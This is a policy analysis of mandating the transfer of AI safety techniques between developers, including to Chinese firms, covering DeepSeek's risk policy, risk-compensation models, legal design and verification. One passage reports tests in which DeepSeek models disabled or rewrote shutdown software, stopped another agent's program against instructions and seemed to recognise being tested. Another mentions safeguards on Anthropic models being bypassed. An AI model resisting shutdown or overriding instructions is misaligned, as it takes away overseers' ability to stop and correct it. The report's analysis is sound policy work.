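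A shared safety technique could hint more strongly at a developer's capabilities than a warning would. A filter designed to supervise agents that work alone for a month would suggest that its developer has such agents or expects to have them soon. This would give a competitor that received the filter a reason to speed up, and having the filter would make speeding up seem safer.

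## What recipients would do with the methods

A shared safety technique can protect people only if the recipient uses it. Recipients might ignore it, or they might use it and then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### What Chinese developers already do

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available and places it in one of three tiers:

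| Tier | Capability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The model passes a safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines |

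*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that before DeepSeek openly releases any model, it tests the model without the filters used on its own service, because a downloaded model comes without them.

DeepSeek also seems to have learned from published work. Its policy refers to red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The first version of that framework recommended two American-made tests of biological knowledge, WMDP and LAB-Bench, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). No government had to require anyone to share the tests or the framework.

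The policy has weak points. The tiers are relative, so if another company released a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### Knowledge, cost or motive?

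Chinese developers already do the safety work their government demands. Since 2023, companies offering the public a model that could influence opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, including banned content, discrimination and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, and that measures against catastrophes remain underdeveloped. A state-led project to build a safety benchmark also targeted everyday problems, such as data leaks and false statements (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

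The Chinese term for "AI safety" can also mean "AI security", so an official who promises safer AI may be thinking of stopping models from giving politically sensitive answers rather than from helping people make dangerous pathogens. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging.

Voluntary promises have had less visible effect than regulation. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged to test models before releasing them. China Economic Review reports that only nine of the 857 releases SemiAnalysis examined had published safety results by launch. The count goes back to 2021, so many of those models came out before the pledge. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

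Recent tests suggest that some of the remaining problems are easy to fix and others are not. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, an instruction any developer could write. But in another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. A better alignment method might help there, though it is unclear whether anyone has one. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it may behave differently in normal use.

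Concordia AI found a similar problem in a DeepSeek model, which tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the service's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek's filters therefore work fairly well on its own service, but the company lacks protection that stays in the weights after someone downloads them. An American developer could help by sharing its methods for filtering dangerous material out of training data, since that safeguard is hard to remove.

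Chinese organisations have asked for help mainly with testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, examined how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker on technical safety, evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for limiting what models may do and controlling their deployment. The report calls for evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies that more countries can use. Developers can share these fairly safely. The report does not represent the companies' views.

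There is less evidence about the resources recipients would need. China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is a coalition of existing organisations with limited resources, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. One member, the government-affiliated research institute CAICT, evaluated 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk. Even if a test is free, the main burden for companies may be the computing power it uses, because chips that run safety tests can't train the next model at the same time.

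Lack of motive seems to be the largest obstacle to adoption overall. Chinese developers can already read about most tests and simple safeguards, and they adopt them when regulators insist. A transfer requirement would help most where knowledge is scarce, as with reliable agents and safeguards for open weights. For methods developers can already read about, a Chinese rule requiring tests for catastrophic risks, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, would probably achieve more than an American rule requiring companies to share such tests.

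### When a safer model leads to more risk

A recipient that adopts a safety technique may then take more risk, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster in the rain and lose some or all of the extra safety. Under moral hazard, by contrast, an insured driver may take more risks because someone else will pay for the damage, although insurance doesn't make a crash less likely at any given speed.

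Suppose a rival has a model with a 20% chance of causing a serious accident if the rival deploys it. A safety technique would cut the chance to 8%, and the rival would then certainly deploy the model. Without the technique, it would deploy with probability q. The chance of an accident is 0.20 × q without sharing and 0.08 with it, so sharing lowers the risk only if

0.20q > 0.08, or q > 0.4

| Chance that the rival would deploy anyway (q) | Accident risk without sharing | Accident risk with sharing |
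|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 40% | 8% | 8% |
| 70% | 14% | 8% |
| 100% | 20% | 8% |

A technique is worth sharing if q is above the new accident chance divided by the old one. A technique that cut the chance from 20% to 2% would be worth sharing if q was above 0.1, while one that cut it only to 16% would be worth sharing only if q was above 0.8. Sharing a weak safety technique is therefore more likely to backfire than sharing a strong one.

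A technique can also increase expected accidents when the rival would have deployed the model anyway. If customers trust the safer model and use it three times as much, and accidents rise in proportion to use, the expected number of accidents is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, compared with 0.20 without the technique. The calculation leaves out the benefits of deployment, such as better medical advice, which might justify some extra risk.

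Evaluation methods can have the opposite effect. If a test shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer may hold it back. If q, the probability of release, fell from 90% to 50% and the model did not change, the accident risk would fall from 18% to 10%.

### How to estimate q

Developers' past releases are some guide to what they would release without help. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash even though the model tended to disable shutdown software, and Fangcun says it was the most-used model in the week after its release on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. That release and the hundreds of Chinese releases without published safety results suggest that q is close to 1 for ordinary chatbots and coding agents, so safety techniques for those models are probably worth sharing.

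That record is a poor guide to models that could help someone make a pathogen. Under its new policy, DeepSeek will not release a model if it considers the risk unacceptable. If it keeps that promise, q is low for the most dangerous models, and the committee might decide to publish the weights precisely because it had a safeguard from an American company. American companies that make release depend on safety assessments would face the same temptation.

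The most useful evidence would be records of these decisions. A regulator could ask how many models a company had held back, for how long, and whether it released them after adding a safeguard. DeepSeek's policy requires written records for L3 models, but those records are internal. Researchers could also compare companies' releases before and after someone publishes a new safeguard. If companies that lacked the safeguard soon begin releasing riskier models, while companies that already had something similar do not, it probably changed the first group's decisions.

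### When a state that is behind takes the gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, presents a mathematical model of when states deploy a risky technology. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe.

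The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between the states and ranges from 0 to 1. A disaster gives both −1. Each state would therefore rather lose than cause a disaster, but this preference weakens as enmity grows.

In one example, the leader starts at level 2, the other state starts at level 1, and e is 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time the leader deploys it. The first column below gives the chance for the most powerful version, and the last column is calculated from the model:

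| Risk from the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the state behind catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the other waits. If it catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
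| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 6% |

Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states stop waiting. Even at 6%, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

Risk compensation matters less between bitter enemies. When e is 0.6, the states deploy their most powerful versions at higher levels of risk, so a safety improvement is less likely to change what they do and more likely to reduce the total danger. In this respect, sharing a technique with a hostile rival is safer than sharing it with a moderately unfriendly one.

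A state that is behind deploys its technology if enmity is high and the technology has a good chance of working, because it fears defeat almost as much as disaster and may not get a better chance to win. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the state waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

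Chinese developers are months behind the frontier, which is close enough to make such a gamble possible. Whether China would take it depends on how much its leaders fear an American victory. But the mathematical model assumes that one successful deployment ends the race, whereas companies release new AI models every few months without any company winning for good. It also assumes that the technology becomes safer for both states at once, while a transfer requirement would mainly change the recipient's risk.

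Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until a method greatly reduces the risk before sharing it, though they do not conclude that sharing safety research is generally harmful. A law that made developers hand over every technique within, say, 90 days would not let them wait.

### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people in a race behave as such theories predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more money immediately, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

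The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who made unsafe choices half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The results supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players made unsafe choices about as often in the 90% group as in the 60% group, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

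The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers had not planned either test in advance. Being behind did not seem to have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice.

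The experiment is also weak evidence of risk compensation, although nobody in it received a safety technique. Players made more unsafe choices in the 10% group than in the two riskier groups, which is consistent with risk compensation. But the difference was not statistically significant after the first round, and the 60% and 90% groups did not differ. People may respond to large changes in risk but not to smaller ones.

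A game like this can show that competition alone is enough to make some people reckless, but not how often it would make AI companies reckless. A company has lawyers, regulators and months to decide, and its managers may lose their jobs after an accident. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt outsiders, which gives a company less reason to be careful. The finding about opponents is probably the most relevant to companies. If it holds for them, a Chinese developer's caution may depend more on how carefully American developers behave than on which techniques they share.

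### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A government could avoid some of these problems by asking for restraint in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, model such a bargain. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.)

Two states do research that brings everyday benefits, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually lead to a breakthrough that transforms the contest between them. Under the pact, only the leader pursues the breakthrough, and the other state gives up its own research in that area. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both permanently return to pursuing their own interests.

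The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The other state gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new discoveries.

The size of the gap between the states can decide whether the pact holds. In one of the paper's examples, both states accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the state behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. If losing the race were much less harmful, the leader in this example would refuse to share however far ahead it was. When everyday discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind may stop racing even without a pact.

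Paying the other state to stop its research can fail where sharing discoveries works. A state that stops research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay it. It can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep it close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, so the pact can survive in some cases even if one side cannot check what the other is doing.

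Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let five powers keep theirs, and they accepted it only after negotiators added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty contributed to this, as did other causes such as American promises to defend allies. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to do so.

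Under the pact, the leader shares discoveries that make the other state more capable, which the proposed AI law would forbid. Safety techniques alone are probably too small a reward. No Chinese developer is likely to give up work on advanced agents in exchange for a filter that blocks weapons requests.

An unconditional transfer requirement would also remove the leading state's threat to stop sharing, which is part of why the trailing state keeps its promise under the pact. If American law forced companies to share regardless of what China did, China would have no reason to offer anything in return. A law could avoid this by letting the government suspend transfers to a country that broke its commitments.

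### Obedient models for repressive governments

Even if a technique reduces accidents, a recipient may use it to do harm on purpose. Alignment methods help a developer make a model behave as the developer wants, and a government may want models that censor its citizens or watch them. China's 2023 rules require companies to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", as Zhang and colleagues note. A developer could take an American method for teaching a model to refuse questions about bombs and use it to teach a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A government could adapt a filter that detects weapons plans in private conversations to detect plans to protest.

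People in China have little opportunity to object to such uses. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the country's debate about AI is quiet because of "control, not consent".

The main reply is that Chinese companies do not need American help to censor their models. They have had to satisfy the content rules since 2023, and the basic RLHF method is already public. A censor also needs less precision than a company that wants to block only dangerous requests, because officials may not mind if a model refuses some harmless political questions. Withholding alignment methods would therefore still leave Chinese users with a censored model, and that model might also disable its own shutdown software.

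This reply is incomplete, because a more precise filter would make censorship less annoying and harder to notice, so people might be less likely to look for ways around it. The reply is weaker still for surveillance. Watching millions of people closely takes many officials, some of whom may leak information, take bribes or refuse orders. An alignment method that made AI agents follow instructions reliably for weeks could let a repressive government replace many of those officials, which it could not easily do by other means.

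A government that requires sharing could reduce this danger by choosing techniques with little use for controlling people. Advice on sealing off a test environment or a test of whether a model can design a pathogen would not help a censor. Sharing tests for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in DeepSeek's policy, needs more care, because a propaganda office could use them to find the most persuasive version of a model.

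## How a requirement could be written and enforced

A law requiring developers to share safety techniques would have to specify which techniques it covers. The word "safety" is too vague for that, because a company could withhold a technique such as RLHF by labelling it a capabilities technique.

### Naming the techniques

The law could instead define techniques by their measured effects. A regulator might apply a technique to a standard open-weight model and test the model before and after. Suppose the law covered any technique that at least halved the number of successful jailbreaks and raised the average score on capability tests by less than one point. A company could not avoid that rule by relabeling a technique. But RLHF would have stayed under the capability limit, since it slightly lowered some of GPT-3's scores. Some techniques may also work only on frontier models, so a test on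 the standard model would miss them.

A list of named techniques is probably more workable. An entry might read "programs that screen conversations for requests about biological weapons", and a developer could withhold anything not on the list. The US Commerce Department already keeps a similar list for the opposite purpose, controlling exports. It has a temporary category for new technology that officials want to control before they settle on a permanent entry, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the department could use this category for AI models. A safety list could also have provisional entries that lapse after a year unless officials renew them.

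Any list of safety techniques would need frequent revision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties, most of which set a threshold of computing power. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers recommend revising such thresholds every couple of months. Safety techniques probably change at least as fast as these thresholds would.

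Officials would also have to find out that a technique exists. The reports that companies already send to the EU's AI Office describe every safety mitigation, but the office must keep them confidential. If a new law let officials use those reports to build the list, companies would have a reason to make them vaguer. The proposed mandate for small analog models avoids most of these problems because anyone can count a model's weights.

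### Three tiers of information

Safety institutes have a similar problem deciding what to tell one another. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what to share with an international network of such institutes. If information would be useful to the others, the institute would ask whether it contains sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance capability research or endanger national security.

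| Tier | Answers to the two questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | No to both | Standards for testing models and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, testing software such as Inspect, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Unclear on at least one, yes to neither | Detailed test methods, unfinished safety research, forecasts of capabilities, test results for models already released |
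| Share only under high trust | Yes to at least one | Test results and access before a model's release, weights, private datasets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

Information in the top tier might still go to a close ally, but not to the whole network. The same subject can fall into different tiers depending on how detailed the information is. For example, a standard that says which models to test is safe to share, while a full set of tasks and instructions for drawing out a dangerous capability needs more thought before it is shared.

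Thurnherr wrote for institutes that depend on companies' goodwill, and worries that a company would stop cooperating if its secrets leaked. The first question is therefore a poor fit for a transfer requirement. A developer's best misuse filter and its alignment training code are both proprietary, so the framework would put them in the high-trust tier along with model weights. A law that followed the framework would cover mostly standards and definitions, which developers hardly mind sharing. A statute could keep the second question and address the first by paying developers for the proprietary techniques they share.

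### Reviewers and recipients

Someone has to judge what sharing each technique would give away. The developer knows this best, but it would profit from exaggerating. A security agency would also lean towards refusal, because its officials would get the blame for a leak but probably not for an accident that a withheld filter could have prevented. In the 1990s, six US agencies oversaw the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, and it stayed very narrow.

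A technical institute such as CAISI would probably be the best reviewer, perhaps with outside evaluators who see the evidence under terms like those METR had at Anthropic. A deadline would also help. For example, if the reviewers did not object within 60 days, the technique could go to domestic and allied developers, but transfers to rivals would still need explicit approval.

The list and the rules for review should be public, because a developer cannot ask for a technique it has never heard of. Recent US practice is not encouraging, since the government reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

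A law could require recipients to protect what they receive and not pass it on. An American regulator could fine an American recipient that broke this condition, but could do little to a Chinese one except stop the next transfer.

### Payment and proof of delivery

American pesticide law offers one model for setting a price. A company that wants to sell a version of an existing pesticide can rely on safety data that the original maker submitted, as long as it offers to pay for the data. If the two companies can't agree, an arbitrator sets the amount. The original maker first gets up to ten years of exclusive use. That would be far too long in AI, but a few months might preserve some of the reward for being first.

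Pesticide data are easier to share than a safety technique because another company needs only the regulator's permission to rely on the data, while using a safety technique requires learning a skill. A developer could hand over a filter's code and still leave out what makes it work, as BASF left out what made its catalysts work.

As a check, engineers at the government institute could first try to fit the filter to an open-weight model using only what the developer had supplied. If they failed, the developer would have to add whatever was missing before it was paid. The institute could then measure what share of weapons requests the copy blocks. Suppose the original filter blocks 97% and the law requires the copy to block at least 95%. Chance alone can easily move the measured share by one percentage point either way with 1,000 test requests, and by three points with 100, so a small test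 could fail a copy that meets the standard or pass one that doesn't.

That shows whether the code works on the day of the test. To find out whether the developer also shared its know-how, the institute could wait six months, give the recipient a new jailbreak that gets past the filter, and see whether the recipient's own engineers can fix the filter. A failure would not prove that the developer had held something back, since the recipient might have assigned too few people to the work. If several capable recipients failed at the same step, the developer would more likely be the cause.

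### Four designs compared

A legislature could require developers to publish their techniques, or to license them to any developer that asks and pays. It could require them to deliver the techniques to a government institute, which would review them and pass them on. Or it could make sharing part of a treaty in which each country supplies techniques from its own developers. The judgements in the table apply to a finished misuse filter.

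| Design | Leakage | Developers' incentives | Reach | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to all | High and irreversible; attackers can study the filter too | Weak, because competitors pay nothing | Widest, including rivals | Easy to see that a company published something, hard to see what it left out |
| Licensing on request | Moderate; grows with contact between engineers | Fairly good if the price is right | Only developers that want the technique and can pay | Fairly easy, because a paying recipient will complain |
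| Government institute | Fairly low, though the institute becomes a target for spies | Depends on payment and on trust in the institute | Domestic and allied developers; rivals if the government agrees | Easiest, because the institute can test the package |
| Treaty exchange | Depends on the list that governments agree | Weak for companies unless their government pays; better for states, which get something back | Members only, but these could include rivals | Hardest, because inspectors need access abroad |

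Licensing would miss careless companies, which would never ask for a filter. The developers most likely to pay for one already care about safety. A government institute could offer a careless company the filter for free, but someone would still have to make the company use it.

A single law could combine several designs. Developers could publish simple advice, such as how to seal off a test environment, and share filters and tests through an institute. A treaty seems worth the trouble mainly when a government wants a rival's restraint or information in return. Under all four designs, sharing a filter creates a risk, because a jailbreak that defeats one company's copy may also defeat the others.

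### Trade secrets and compensation

In the United States, the main constitutional obstacle comes from a case about the same pesticide law. The chemical company Monsanto objected when the government used its data to approve competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government must pay for them if it takes them. But Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, when the law spelled out how the government could use and disclose such data, because the company had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides.

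An AI developer needs no formal licence to release a model in the United States, so a court might be less willing to say that the developer had accepted a transfer requirement in exchange for a benefit. The developer would have an especially strong claim to compensation for a method it developed before the law took effect.

Compensation could also cost more than a payment meant only to keep research going. In the earlier example, a $3 million payment was enough to make the safety technique profitable again, but sharing it cost the developer $6 million in lost advantage. A court would probably start from the $6 million loss.

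### Cooperation between competitors

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements to, for example, fix prices or divide up customers. A company that hands over a filter because a federal statute requires it has not made such an agreement, so the transfer would probably be safe. Meetings about the transfer are riskier, because an engineer explaining the filter might reveal when the company plans to release its next model. And if the companies agreed to delay models until the filter was ready, they would be restricting what they sell.

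*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers several kinds of cooperation between American developers, from exchanging alignment methods and testing each other's models to pausing development together. Fear of an antitrust investigation can deter developers even when the cooperation is legal. Guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had reassured companies that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

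Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing frameworks for joint research and information sharing. One of these, a 1984 law, protects companies that register a joint research project from the triple damages they could otherwise face in an antitrust case. A transfer requirement could give similar protection to meetings about listed techniques, provided the companies kept records and did not discuss prices or release dates. Even without a requirement, this protection would remove an obstacle to voluntary sharing.

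### Export controls and the June 2026 order

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law can treat that as an export to China. This is a "deemed export", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

Technology and software that a company has published without restrictions mostly fall outside these rules. An American developer can therefore post a filter's code online, where any company in China can read it, but might need a licence to send unpublished code to one of those companies. It would need one if the company were on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Publication is therefore the easiest design under export law, although it also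 leaks the most.

The exemption also limits how far a government can go in withholding capabilities. Companies keep most of their capability research secret for their own reasons. If a company wanted to publish, the government would struggle to stop it, because American courts rarely allow speech to be banned in advance.

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could restrict a model. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and use the models' full hacking abilities. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it took both models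 offline for everyone.

A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

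The legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners everywhere. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

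Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to receiving it. The Review responds that the deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Whether or not the order is legal, it would worry any company that had to share safety techniques with foreigners. A law might require the company to send engineers to a Chinese developer while a private letter barred it from letting its own foreign staff use the model those engineers worked on. A transfer requirement would need to exempt listed techniques from export licensing and prevent a later letter from changing this without a public decision.

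US export controls changed again on November 19, 2026. The Biden administration had added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule formally removes the entry for weights. It also requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are.

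The list currently has no entry specific to model weights. Most misuse filters would probably need no licence unless the recipient was restricted, but hacking tests might need one, because older controls cover some technology for developing intrusion software. The November rule could also affect a joint project that gave Chinese developers a large amount of computing power for safety experiments.

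### What happened to earlier treaty clauses

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required some private mining firms to transfer technology. It set up an international mining company, the Enterprise, to work the deep seabed alongside private firms. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, a firm with a seabed contract had to supply its own on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". Developing countries that applied for certain mining sites could also obtain technology this way. An arbitrator could settle disputes over the terms.

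The convention's definition of technology covered know-how, including "manuals, designs, operating instructions, training and technical advice and assistance". But the United States refused to sign, partly because of the transfer clause, and other industrial countries also stayed out. In July 1994, before the convention came into force, governments adopted an agreement under which the clause "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries would instead look for technology on the market or through joint ventures, and the seabed authority could ask firms and their governments to help.

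The transfer clause therefore failed before it could be tested. It was not the only reason industrial countries stayed out, since they also objected to other seabed rules, including limits on production. The case still shows that countries with the technology can block a requirement by refusing to join, and most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better with weaker wording and more funding. A 1990 amendment required countries to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes to developing countries under "fair and most favourable conditions". It also created a fund, financed by richer countries, to pay the extra costs of switching, which could include patents, designs and royalties. A factory owner in India could therefore buy the technology instead of asking a foreign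 competitor to give it away.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. But Indian firms complained that owners of the technology for one substitute, HFC-134a, asked for very high prices or a controlling share of the business. The protocol also limited trade with countries outside it and required members to give up the old chemicals, so recipients had a strong reason to use the technology they bought. An AI treaty that paid for safety techniques without requiring anyone to adopt them would give recipients less reason to use them.

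The most recent of the three, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, is the weakest on technology transfer. The World Health Assembly adopted it by consensus in May 2025. Under its technology article, countries are to promote the transfer of know-how for making vaccines and other health products "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". Some developing countries had wanted stronger duties. The WHO ran a voluntary pool for such know-how during the Covid pandemic, but none of the leading Western vaccine companies contributed their vaccine technology. The agreement gives these companies little new reason to contribute in another pandemic.

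Governments may find it easier to start with something smaller than a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange technical best practices without negotiating a deal, and keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks. That would avoid the dispute over compulsory sharing, but neither side would have grounds to complain if the other sent nothing useful.

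### What the United States and China could check

If the two countries agreed to exchange techniques, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its promises. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from past cooperation, then consider how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The study's Chinese and Western authors include Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of nuclear assistance appeared earlier. A claim like "our models are safe" is too vague to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo, a builder of verification tools, suggests claims such as that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed an agreed test, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

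Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims. Broadly, oversight means people examine records or facilities, proof relies on mathematics, and infrastructure means the computers themselves supply the evidence.

The three work better together, as a simple case shows. A standard program can turn a model's weights into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it. A Chinese developer could give American inspectors the fingerprint of a model that had passed a shared biology test. Months later, the inspectors could ask for the fingerprint of the model that customers were using. If the two matched, the inspectors would know it was the same model and would learn nothing else about it.

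But the developer could cheat by taking the second fingerprint from a stored copy of the tested model while serving customers a different one. To detect this, inspectors would need either equipment they trusted or observers in the data centre. Either could expose other secrets, the same problem American and Pakistani officials had with nuclear security equipment.

Methods that reveal little about a model have some support in China. Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in the essay *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for records that show any tampering and for cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights or data.

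These methods are better suited to checking what a recipient does than what a sender has held back. A fingerprint can show that a tested model is in use, and anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the test. But a fingerprint can't show that an American company hasn't kept a better filter to itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) counts such negative claims among the main difficulties of checking any AI agreement, though it concludes that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Shih and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and work with officials and companies.
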